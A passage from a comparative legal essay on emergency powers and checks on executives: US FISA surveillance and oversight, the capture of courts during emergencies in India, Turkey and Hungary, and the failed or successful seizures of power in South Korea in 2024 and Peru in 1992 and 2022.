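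More than a dozen judges of the court approved the collection over the following years, so the government could fairly say it had not acted alone. But the judges heard no opposing lawyer, and the court did not write an opinion explaining its reading of Section 215 until August 2013. Dyzenhaus would probably call this a grey hole, because the court's approval made the collection look lawful even though the judges had not tested the argument for it much.

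Secrecy also undermines the coordination that Weingast's theory depends on, because people can hardly recognise a violation of a law when the interpretation in use is classified. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew the secret interpretation, but in 2011 he could only warn that Americans would be stunned to learn of it.

### Disclosure, a court ruling and an expiry date

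In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. In June *The Guardian* published an order to the phone company Verizon, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could now sue, using the order as evidence.

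In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that Congress created on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, reported on the collection of phone records. The board, whose members can see classified material, found by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the collection. It could not identify a single case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

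In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the ACLU in *ACLU v. Clapper*, holding that the government's reading of Section 215 left the word "relevant" with almost no meaning. The government argued that Congress had accepted this reading by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011, but the judges held that Congress could not ratify a programme that many of its members and the whole public knew nothing about. This reasoning places an important limit on the idea from *Dames & Moore* that long silence implies consent. The court did not order an immediate stop to the programme, however, because Section 215 was to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating its future.

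The USA FREEDOM Act became law on 2 June 2015, a day after Section 215 lapsed. It banned bulk collection, left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to request them using a specific search term that the surveillance court had approved. The government also had to review the court's important opinions for release. The NSA still collected 151 million call records in 2016 while following 42 targets, because it could also collect the records of the targets' contacts. The agency shut down this smaller programme in 2019 after technical problems, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

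An expiry date alone would probably not have achieved this. Section 215 had also been due to expire in May 2011, and Congress extended it for four years, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate. The main difference by 2015 was that members of Congress knew what they were voting on. Disclosure alone was not enough either, since the 2005 leak led to a statute that allowed much of what the newspaper had exposed. In 2015 opponents had a published order, a ruling against it and a deadline that favoured them if Congress did nothing. President Barack Obama had also come to support ending bulk collection, which may explain part of the difference between the two votes.

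### Section 702 since 2024

The government targets nearly 350,000 foreigners a year under Section 702, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), and it also picks up the messages of Americans who communicate with them. The FBI can search the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant. It has admitted improper searches for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. Congress renewed the section for two years in 2024. It tightened the rules for the FBI but did not require a warrant.

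Defenders of Section 702 have much better evidence than defenders of Section 215 had. In 2025, almost two thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings contained information from Section 702, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that the government should not need a separate warrant to look at messages it had already collected lawfully. FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov.

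But those counts depend on how a search is defined. Analysts had used filters to narrow a broad set of results to one American's messages without recording this as a separate search. According to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the surveillance court objected on 17 March 2026 but approved another year of collection. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the Justice Department now treats use of the FBI's filter as a search and records it. As with the 2004 redefinition of "acquired", the rule stayed the same while officials decided that an activity fell outside it.

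Federal law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary of it by 13 September. It had not done so by late October, when Wyden and another senator protested in writing. Congress was then deciding whether to renew Section 702, and the court's criticism was not yet public.

Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702 in April, but renewal failed in June. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a longer extension, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 to 198, and the section lapsed the next day. Many Democrats who had supported the law turned against it because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Posner and Vermeule would recognise this as a political restraint,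 since distrust of one official blocked renewal after nearly two decades of argument about warrants had failed to do so.

The lapse has changed little so far. Under the law's transition rules, court orders already in force continue until they expire, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, and the companies keep their legal protection. The new director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the amount collected had not fallen substantially. The lapse did, however, end a safeguard in the same part of FISA, which had required court orders for targeting Americans abroad. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

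Some senators were already considering how to bypass Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 6 June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, "to remedy the gap left by the lapse". Such an order could cover some collection abroad, where FISA has always left presidents more freedom, but an order covering collection inside the United States would conflict with the exclusivity clause, which did not lapse. A government could revive Yoo's argument to claim that the clause does not bind the president.

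The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is less able to expose such a claim than it was in 2014. In January 2025 the White House told its three Democratic members to resign and dismissed those who refused. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that has five seats and needs three members to conduct official oversight. In April 2026 the board's staff issued its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, which praised the programme and raised the concern that the FBI might be searching its data for Americans too rarely. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member. The board answered that it had followed rules for operating without a quorum, which its full membership had adopted in 2024.

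Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, warning that the board would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling in July. It reasoned that Congress must explicitly restrict the president's power to dismiss members, and had not done so in the board's statute. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the two members' lawyer told the court that Congress had shown its intention to restrict that power by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a key clause from its statute.

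## Disabling the courts and bodies that enforce limits

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still has every duty Congress gave it, but too few members to perform most of them. A government can similarly weaken a court while leaving the rules it is supposed to enforce in the constitution, by dismissing judges, appointing extra ones, narrowing the cases they may hear or ignoring their rulings.

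Legal scholars have two terms for disabling courts and enforcement bodies by lawful means. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes elected leaders who use their mandate to change laws and constitutions to advance an illiberal agenda. David Landau's *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013) covers a narrower practice, amending or replacing a constitution to make a country significantly less democratic. A statute that forces older judges to retire could be part of autocratic legalism but not of abusive constitutionalism, which requires a change to the constitution itself.

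Such changes are hard to resist because each follows the proper procedure. Scheppele also describes a "Frankenstate", each of whose rules exists in some respectable democracy but which together leave nobody able to check the leader. In Weingast's theory, people resist together when a ruler commits an obvious breach, and a leader who follows the proper procedure at each step may never commit one.

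### India's Emergency

On 12 June 1975 a judge in Allahabad ruled that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had broken election law in her 1971 campaign. He voided her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her remain prime minister during her appeal, but without a vote in parliament. On 25 June the opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan told a rally in Delhi that soldiers and police should not obey illegal orders. That night the president signed a declaration of emergency at Gandhi's request, and her cabinet learned of it the next morning.

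The constitution allowed an emergency for war, external aggression or "internal disturbance", and Gandhi cited the last. India had seen two years of strikes and violent protests, so the claim had some basis, but the timing suggests the Allahabad ruling mattered more. Police arrested opposition leaders before dawn. The Shah Commission, an inquiry set up by the next government, counted almost 35,000 people detained without trial under a security statute and about 76,000 arrested under wartime defence rules.

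On 27 June the president suspended the right to go to court to enforce several fundamental rights, including Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty. Detainees argued that they could still seek habeas corpus if the police had not followed the detention statute, and nine of the country's high courts agreed. In April 1976 the Supreme Court overruled them by four to one in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*. The majority reasoned that personal liberty had no legal protection apart from Article 21, so nobody could challenge even an unlawful or malicious detention while the president's order lasted. The attorney general had conceded during the hearing that, on this view, the courts could do nothing if a policeman killed someone out of personal spite.

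Justice H. R. Khanna dissented. He argued that even before India had a constitution, the state had no power to take life or liberty without legal authority, so suspending one article could not create that power. In January 1977 the government passed over Khanna, who was next in seniority, and appointed a judge from the majority as chief justice. Khanna resigned. In 1973 Gandhi had similarly passed over three judges who had just ruled against her government. Her government also transferred sixteen high court judges to other states in 1976.

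India's parliament amended the constitution to limit what courts could review. The 38th Amendment, which took effect on 1 August 1975, made the president's decision to declare an emergency final and barred any court from questioning it. Nine days later, the 39th removed disputes over the prime minister's election from the courts and declared Indira Gandhi's election valid, one day before the Supreme Court was due to hear her appeal. The 42nd, in late 1976, extended parliament's term from five years to six and barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments.

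The judges defended their own powers better than they defended prisoners. In 1973 the Supreme Court had held that parliament could not use amendments to destroy the constitution's basic structure, an idea close to one Schmitt had proposed in 1928. In November 1975 the court used this doctrine to strike down the part of the 39th Amendment that validated Gandhi's election, though it upheld the election under a statute that parliament had changed retroactively. In 1980 it struck down the 42nd Amendment's bar on reviewing amendments. Madison expected officials to protect their own branch and hoped that this would protect everyone else, but the judges' defense of their powers did not help the detainees of 1976.

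### The 1977 election and the 44th Amendment

In January 1977 Gandhi called an election for March, although parliament had already postponed it. Historians disagree about why. She may have believed reports that she would win, or may have wanted to answer critics who called her a dictator. Her party, Congress, fell from 352 seats to 154, and she lost her own seat. She had the Emergency revoked on 21 March, 21 months after it began, and then left office.

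The Janata Party, an alliance of her opponents, then rewrote the emergency clause. Most of the 44th Amendment took effect in June 1979.

| Subject | Rules during Gandhi's Emergency | After the 44th Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | War, external aggression or internal disturbance | War, external aggression or armed rebellion |
| Who must ask for it | The prime minister could act without the cabinet | The cabinet, in writing |
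| Approval by parliament | Within two months, by simple majority | Within one month, by two thirds of those voting and a majority of all members in each house |
| Renewal | None required | Every six months, by the same majorities |
| Ending it early | The government's choice | A simple majority of the lower house can end it, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting within 14 days |
| Life and personal liberty | The president could stop courts from enforcing them | Courts can always enforce them |
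| Speech, assembly and similar freedoms | Lost their protection in any emergency | Lose it only in war or external aggression |
| Court review of the declaration | Barred | The bar is gone |

The amendment also returned parliament's term to five years. Another clause would have tightened the rules on preventive detention, but it needed a separate government order to take effect, and no government has issued one in the decades since.

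These rules might not have stopped Gandhi in 1975. An emergency now needs the same majorities in parliament as a constitutional amendment, and she obtained those several times while her opponents were in jail. Her cabinet endorsed the declaration without dissent when it learned of it afterward, so it would probably have signed a written request. The narrower grounds would have been a greater obstacle, because she could hardly have described strikes and rallies as an armed rebellion. The rule on life and liberty removes the legal basis of *ADM Jabalpur*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2017. Both changes still depend on judges who are willing to apply them.

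India has not had a national emergency since 1977, but its governments have other powers. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study comparing five countries reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government has readily used emergency powers against opposition-run states. In 2018 and 2019, the government combined such powers with a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. It has also had the president issue so many orders that the study calls the result undeclared rule by executive decree. The clauses for taking over a state government or issuing ordinances are separate from the national emergency clause, and the 44th Amendment restricted them much less.

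### Turkey after the coup attempt

On 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. Aircraft bombed parliament, and about 250 people died resisting the coup. Few governments would have managed without emergency powers after the attack. But by the next day, the council that supervises judges had suspended 2,745 of them. The government said they belonged to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom it blamed for the coup. Nobody could have investigated that many judges in a few hours, which suggests that officials had prepared the lists earlier.

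Turkey's cabinet declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016, and parliament extended it seven times, until July 2018. The constitution let the cabinet, meeting under the president, issue emergency decrees. Some decrees permanently dismissed thousands of people, listed by name in annexes, without a hearing. In total, the decrees dismissed about 125,000 public employees. More than 4,000 judges and prosecutors, over a quarter of the total, also lost their posts. Parliament was supposed to review each decree promptly, but did not vote on most of them until early 2018.

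Police detained two members of the Constitutional Court the day after the coup attempt. On 4 August the other members unanimously dismissed them, relying on information from the two judges' social circle and on a belief the other members had formed over time. In October the main opposition party asked the court to strike down two of the emergency decrees. The court refused to consider the case because Article 148 of the constitution barred it from hearing challenges to such decrees.

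The refusal was a defensible reading of the text, but it abandoned an older and better reading. In 1991 the court had held that it could first check whether a decree was really an emergency decree, meaning one that concerned the emergency and applied only where and while the emergency lasted. A lifelong dismissal would have had difficulty passing that test. The judges had just seen what could happen to a member of the court, but nobody can show that they changed their minds out of fear.

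In January 2017 the government created a commission to hear complaints from people the decrees had dismissed. That June, the European Court of Human Rights told a dismissed teacher to apply first to the commission, which had not yet decided any cases. By early 2023 the commission had accepted about 18,000 complaints and rejected about 109,000. It fits Dyzenhaus's description of a grey hole, and it kept cases out of the European Court for years.

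When the Constitutional Court did rule against the government's interests, other judges refused to obey. In January 2018 it found that the detention of two journalists, Mehmet Altan and Şahin Alpay, violated their rights. The criminal courts would not release them, and both stayed in prison for months.

Erdoğan made many of the gains permanent through a referendum on 16 April 2017, nine months after the coup attempt and still under emergency rule. The leaders of the main pro-Kurdish party were in jail, and emergency decrees had closed many newspapers and broadcasters. On the day of the vote, the electoral board decided to count ballot papers that lacked the stamp the law required. The changes passed with 51.4 percent of the vote. They abolished the office of prime minister and let the president issue decrees in ordinary times. They also let him fill, directly or through his justice minister,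 six of the thirteen seats on the council that appoints and disciplines judges, while parliament chose the other seven. A few days after the emergency ended in July 2018, parliament passed a law that let the authorities keep dismissing officials for three more years.

### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's 2010 election. Amending the constitution took two thirds of the single-chamber parliament. One clause required four fifths to agree on the rules for drafting a new constitution, but two thirds could repeal that clause, and Fidesz did so. Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 with only the governing parties' votes.

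Fidesz took control of the Constitutional Court and reduced its powers in stages. In the summer of 2010 it changed how parliament nominated judges, so that Fidesz no longer needed another party's agreement. When the court struck down a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament took away most of its power to review laws on taxes and the budget. Parliament then raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and their terms from nine years to twelve. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of the court, and an amendment that year let the judges review constitutional amendments only for errors of procedure.

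Fidesz also used retirement ages to choose judges. In 2011 it lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges to 62, which forced many senior judges out. The European Union's highest court found this unlawful in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) adds that in 2013 Fidesz lifted the retirement age for constitutional judges so that five it favoured could remain.

Emergency rule came later, starting in 2015, when Fidesz created a "state of crisis due to mass migration" by ordinary statute. The government extended it to the whole country in 2016 and declared a "state of danger" over the coronavirus in March 2020. Decrees issued under the state of danger lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them, but on 30 March parliament passed an enabling law, by 137 votes to 53, that extended them in advance for as long as the danger lasted. The law had no sunset clause. Parliament could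 withdraw its consent, but only if Fidesz members voted against their own government.

The enabling law ended in June 2020. The government declared a new state of danger that November, and in May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to permit a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country. Orbán then declared one over the war in Ukraine. The study of five countries found that he often used these powers for matters unrelated to the crisis. In April 2020, for example, a decree diverted the local taxes of a Samsung factory from the opposition-run town of Göd to the county, which Fidesz controlled. *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that the government used the war as grounds for more than 170 decrees.

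Hungary's parliament later had to authorise decrees that overrode statutes. According to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, argued in February 2026 that this formal requirement did not limit the government.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Tisza turned 54 percent of the vote into about 70 percent of the seats, almost exactly what Fidesz had done in 2022. The electoral system gives the winner extra seats, but Tisza would have had the two thirds needed to amend the constitution even without them, according to an estimate by the research group Political Capital cited in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

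The state of danger expired on 13 May without an extension. Magyar had asked the outgoing government for a short one because about 160 decrees were still in force and ending them suddenly might have caused legal chaos, according to Do Rzeczy's *Stan wyjątkowy na Węgrzech. Magyar*. His government wanted to end the decrees, but after six years it had come to depend on some of them. Parliament passed a new law to keep some, including farm subsidies and limits on fuel prices, as Europa Press' *Hungría levanta el estado de emergencia vigente desde la crisis del coronavirus* reports.

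In September the government also extended the other emergency, the migration crisis, to 31 December. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026), no conditions existed that could justify it.

Magyar then moved against the officials Orbán had left behind. President Tamás Sulyok and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, both refused to resign. The constitution allowed parliament to impeach a president, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the case. Tisza instead proposed a 17th amendment to the Fundamental Law to end Sulyok's term and restore a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which Polt had reached. The public had five days to comment.

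In June Sulyok asked the court to explain what limits applied to amendments aimed at particular people. Seven of its judges withdrew because the question affected them personally, and Balaton Zeitung's *Präsident akzeptiert Entscheidung des Verfassungsgerichts* reports that this left too few to decide it. The court also could not have ruled on the content of the amendment removing Fidesz's judges once parliament passed it, because the limit Fidesz imposed in 2013 to protect its own amendments was still in force.

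Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz and its ally absent, according to Zaikova's *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president*. Sulyok signed it, saying he had no choice if he respected the letter of the law. Four judges over 70, including Polt, left the court on 1 September, and two others left because of the amendment or the end of their terms. By mid-September parliament had chosen six of the court's fifteen members. One of them, Pál Sonnevend, now heads the court, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarský parlament zvolil za predsedu Ústavného súdu Pála Sonnevenda* (2026). Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes de la Corte* (2026) reports that another five judges will reach 70 within two years, so Tisza may choose eleven of the fifteen by 2028.

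Human Rights Watch compared the age limit to what Fidesz did to judges in 2011. Magyar's defenders can answer that Fidesz had removed this limit to keep its own judges, and that the alternative was to leave a captured court in place for years. András Baka lost his post as head of the Supreme Court before his term ended, after he criticised Orbán's judicial reforms. He thinks the removals are justified if they lead to a new constitutional order, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.

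The amendment contains evidence for both views. It restores the court's powers over taxes and the budget, reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority to change, and cuts judges' terms to nine years. A party that only wanted power would have had less reason to do any of this. But the amendment also bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, which mostly affects the older parties, since Tisza's politicians are newcomers. A single party also chose all six new judges. One of them, Nóra Chronowski, said at her hearing that she would see striking down a law as proof that the constitutional transition had succeeded, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026). Such a ruling against Magyar would be much better evidence of the judges' independence than anything in their biographies.

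Hungary's courts have not regained public trust. Only 31 percent of Hungarians rated judicial independence as good in 2026, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to European Commission survey results reported in EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

### The three cases compared

| | India | Turkey | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Emergency first, then amendments that barred court review | Emergency and mass dismissals together, then a new system of government | Court and constitution first, then emergencies |
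| Speed | First arrests overnight, two amendments within seven weeks | 2,745 judges suspended in a day, referendum after nine months | About three years to control the Constitutional Court |
| Reversal | Voters after 21 months, then a new parliament and the Supreme Court | None so far | Voters after 16 years, then a new two-thirds majority, still in progress |

Dagan and Benvenisty's five-country study in *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (2026), the source of the Israeli summary, also covers South Korea and Venezuela. It finds that emergencies damaged democracy through formal emergency powers, other powers that work like them, and rhetoric that presents ordinary political aims as urgent. It uses *autocratization* only for gradual change led by elected politicians, and treats coups and self-coups separately.

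The study concludes that emergencies can speed up and deepen autocratization. That describes Turkey very well but Hungary less well, because Fidesz held a majority on the Constitutional Court two years before its first migration emergency. Fidesz did redraft the emergency clauses early on, but its two-thirds majority could already change any law it disliked. The emergencies mainly let it act faster and without debate.

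Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries that had both emergencies and democratic decline, so their cases cannot show how often one leads to the other. They acknowledge that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. A comparison across many countries would address that question better.

Voters, not courts, removed Gandhi's government in India and Orbán's in Hungary. This gives some support to Posner and Vermeule's view that politics restrains leaders when law does not. But Orbán governed for sixteen years first, and in Turkey the emergency weakened the press and opposition parties on which political restraint depends. Gandhi and Orbán also both left office after losing. If either had cancelled the election or refused to leave, nothing suggests that their captured or frightened courts would have forced them out.

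The repairs may not last equally well. The Janata Party lacked a two-thirds majority in India's upper house, so it needed votes from Congress to pass the 44th Amendment, and Congress rejected some of Janata's proposals. When Gandhi returned to power in 1980 with a very large majority, she left the new emergency rules alone. Her son's government made an exception for Punjab in 1988 but never used it, and parliament repealed it within two years. Magyar needed no votes from other parties, and Fidesz calls the election of the new judges illegitimate. If Fidesz ever wins two thirds again, it will have little reason to keep either the judges or the rules under which they were elected.

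## South Korea and Peru: why seizures of power failed or succeeded

When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, he did not control the courts, and his opponents controlled the National Assembly, the single-chamber parliament. They had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials since he took office and were cutting his budget. Yoon also claimed there had been election fraud. He sent soldiers to the Assembly, but it voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it.

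The Assembly relied on Article 77 of the 1987 constitution. Under this article, the president may proclaim martial law "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency", according to *FALQs*, a Law Library of Congress guide (Umeda, 2024). He must discuss it with the cabinet beforehand and notify the Assembly without delay. If "a majority of the total members" of the Assembly request that martial law be lifted, "the President shall comply" (fifth paragraph, Asia Pacific Forum's English text). The Assembly had 300 members, so a request needed 151 votes.

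### The night of 3 December

*Overcoming Emergency Martial Law and Restoring Democracy in the Republic of Korea* (Kim, 2025) gives a detailed timeline. As the Assembly's secretary general, Kim Min-ki directed the defence of the building, so he may overstate how much his staff achieved.

Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. and accused the Assembly of becoming a den of criminals. A decree then banned the political activities of the Assembly and local councils, prohibited public gatherings, restricted the press and allowed arrests without warrants. More than 1,800 police officers sealed off the Assembly's grounds.

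More than a thousand staff, aides and party officials pushed through the police lines. Kim was at home 50 kilometres away and reached the Assembly by taxi in 38 minutes. Many Assembly members, including the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the outer fence. At 11:57 p.m. Woo told the country that the Assembly would respond through constitutional procedures.

More than 190 special forces soldiers arrived by helicopter, and over 400 armed troops entered the grounds. At 12:34 a.m. soldiers broke windows and climbed into the main building. By 12:41 some had reached the hall leading to the chamber, where staff blocked their way. People elsewhere in the building put up barricades and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

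At 1:01 a.m. Woo announced that all 190 members present had voted to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's own People Power Party, according to Radio Pakistan's *Martial law lifted South Korea after parliament votes*. The Asia Business Daily's *Woo Won-sik "Emergency Martial Law Must Be Lifted"* reports that Woo declared martial law invalid and told the soldiers and police to leave, and that those inside the main building did so.

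Martial law was still legally in force when the soldiers left the building, because only the president could lift it. Before dawn Yoon announced that he had withdrawn the troops and would accept the Assembly's request. The cabinet lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

### What the constitution contributed

Under Article 77, the obvious move for Yoon's opponents was to get 151 members into the chamber and vote. An ordinary bill would have been much slower. According to KLRI's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), an official translation, the president has 15 days to sign a bill or return it. If he returns it, the Assembly needs two thirds of the members present to pass it again. The president has no part in a vote under Article 77, whereas an American president can veto a resolution that ends an emergency. The South Korean president also cannot dissolve the Assembly, as Hindenburg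 dissolved the Reichstag in July 1930.

The third paragraph of Article 77 lists what martial law may affect, including warrants, free speech, the press, and the powers of the executive and the judiciary, but not the legislature. Anyone who read it could see that Yoon had no authority to ban the Assembly's activities. Whether South Korea faced a "similar national emergency" was more open to argument, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on it.

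But Yoon could also see from the precise voting rule what he had to prevent. The rule requires a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. According to the Constitutional Court's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), Yoon told commanders that the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet and ordered them to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there". The resolution passed with 39 votes to spare, so removing 40 members would have defeated it.

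### What people contributed

The court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". Two colonels in the Capital Defence Command went further. Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters' entry into restricted airspace by about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. Cho Sung-hyun testified that he was ordered to pull legislators out of the building. He told the troops coming up behind him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

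Other units obeyed orders. Soldiers at the National Election Commission took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly.

Kim says that he, Woo and senior officials had met repeatedly since the summer to prepare the Assembly for martial law. That night, the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself climbing the Assembly's fence and asked people to come. Thousands did, and television showed the country what the soldiers were doing. Under the coordination model, this would have encouraged others to join.

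The 18 votes from Yoon's party are good evidence that some people who shared his politics rejected his methods. The absences are harder to interpret because police and troops reportedly kept out most of the 110 members who missed the vote, and a change of venue for a party meeting confused Yoon's own members, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote*.

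Luck helped too. Colonel Kim had delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and soldiers were still in the hall outside the chamber 20 minutes before the vote. If someone else had been on duty, the soldiers might have reached the chamber before enough members did.

An earlier South Korean case shows that the rule could do little without people willing to act on it. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) lists abuses of martial law in 1952, 1971, 1972, 1979 and 1980. The constitution in force in 1980 also required the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members asked. The Assembly was due to meet on 20 May 1980 to discuss lifting martial law. On 17 May, General Chun Doo-hwan and his allies extended martial law to the whole country, and soldiers shut the Assembly before it could meet. Troops then killed hundreds of people who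 rose against military rule in the city of Gwangju.

### Yoon's removal and trials

Impeaching a president takes two thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes. On 7 December 2024 most of Yoon's party boycotted the vote, so only 195 members took part. A week later 204 voted to impeach him. The opposition held 192 seats, so at least 12 members of his own party must have voted with it. Yoon lost his powers while the Constitutional Court considered the case.

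At least six Constitutional Court justices had to agree to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court had only eight of its nine justices and that two were due to retire on 18 April 2025. All eight voted for removal on 4 April. Won reports that the presidential office lowered its flag within 20 minutes.

Yoon had argued that martial law was only a warning about the opposition's behaviour and ended too quickly to do harm. The justices agreed that the number of impeachment motions was unusual and said the Assembly should have compromised more. But they found that he could have answered these motions in court and sent bills back to the Assembly, and that he had no right to use soldiers to issue a warning. They also found that he had briefly told some ministers about his plan without letting them deliberate.

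Lee won the election that followed in June 2025. By early December 2026, the main criminal cases against Yoon stood as follows.

- *Insurrection.* A district court sentenced him to life in prison on 19 February 2026. The special counsel is again asking for the death penalty on appeal, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon maintains that declaring martial law is not in itself insurrection.
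- *Bypassing the cabinet and resisting arrest.* The Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence on 9 July 2026, which makes it final. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) adds that he had falsified the martial law proclamation to hide the lack of a proper cabinet discussion, and later destroyed it.
- *Drone flights over Pyongyang.* Prosecutors say Yoon sent drones into North Korea in October 2024 to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. His lawyers say the flights answered North Korea's balloons carrying rubbish. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports.

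Such prison sentences may deter the next president from trying to seize power, but they could also make an attempt harder to stop. A president who expects to die in prison if he backs down has less reason to obey a legislature's vote against him.

Lee's party and five others tried to strengthen Article 77 in 2026. Under their draft, martial law would end at once if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours (Kim and Shim, 2026, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). A blockade that kept members out would then end martial law instead of prolonging it. The amendment needed votes from 191 of the Assembly's 286 sitting members, but the People Power Party boycotted the session on 7 May and only 178 members attended (The Korea Herald, *Opposition boycotts 'indisputable' amendment to Constitution*). The party's leader called the amendment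 a ploy to extend Lee's rule. In November a new Speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, restarted the effort and ruled out a consecutive term for the sitting president (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*).

### Fujimori in 1992 and Castillo in 2022

On 5 April 1992 Alberto Fujimori announced that he was dissolving Peru's Congress, where the opposition had a majority, and would rule by decree. Peru's 1979 constitution let the president dissolve only the lower chamber, and only if that chamber had brought down three cabinets, which it had not done. It also provided that nobody owed obedience to a government that usurped power.

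Fujimori had the army's support and sent a tank to the steps of Congress. Members met elsewhere in Lima, declared the presidency vacant and swore in his first vice-president, Máximo San Román. They had done roughly what a constitution could require of them, but the army ignored San Román, and Fujimori stayed in power until 2000.

Most Peruvians supported Fujimori. Congress was unpopular, and the government was at war with the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. The Cato Institute puts his approval above 80 percent at the time of the coup, though some of that support may have come after the coup had succeeded.

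Pedro Castillo tried something similar on 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote for the third time on removing him. His party had won only 37 of the 130 seats, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Was Peru's President Impeached?*. He announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, ruling by decree, imposing a curfew and reorganising the courts. The 1993 constitution let a president dissolve Congress only after it had denied confidence to two cabinets, and even by Castillo's own disputed count it had done so only once.

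Castillo's vice-president and much of his cabinet turned against him almost at once. The armed forces and police issued a joint statement that cited the article on dissolution and said they would not comply with acts against the constitutional order. Congress went ahead with its vote. The motion needed 87 votes and got 101, including six from the party that had brought him to power, according to Impunity Observer's *Pedro Castillo's True Colors* (2023). His own bodyguards arrested him in traffic on the way to the Mexican embassy, according to New Left Review's *After Castillo*.

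| | South Korea, 2024 | Peru, 1992 | Peru, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rule | A majority of all members can end martial law | Dissolution of the lower chamber only, after three cabinets fall | Dissolution only after Congress refuses confidence to two cabinets |
| Armed forces | Deployed, but many held back | Backed the president | Refused to comply |
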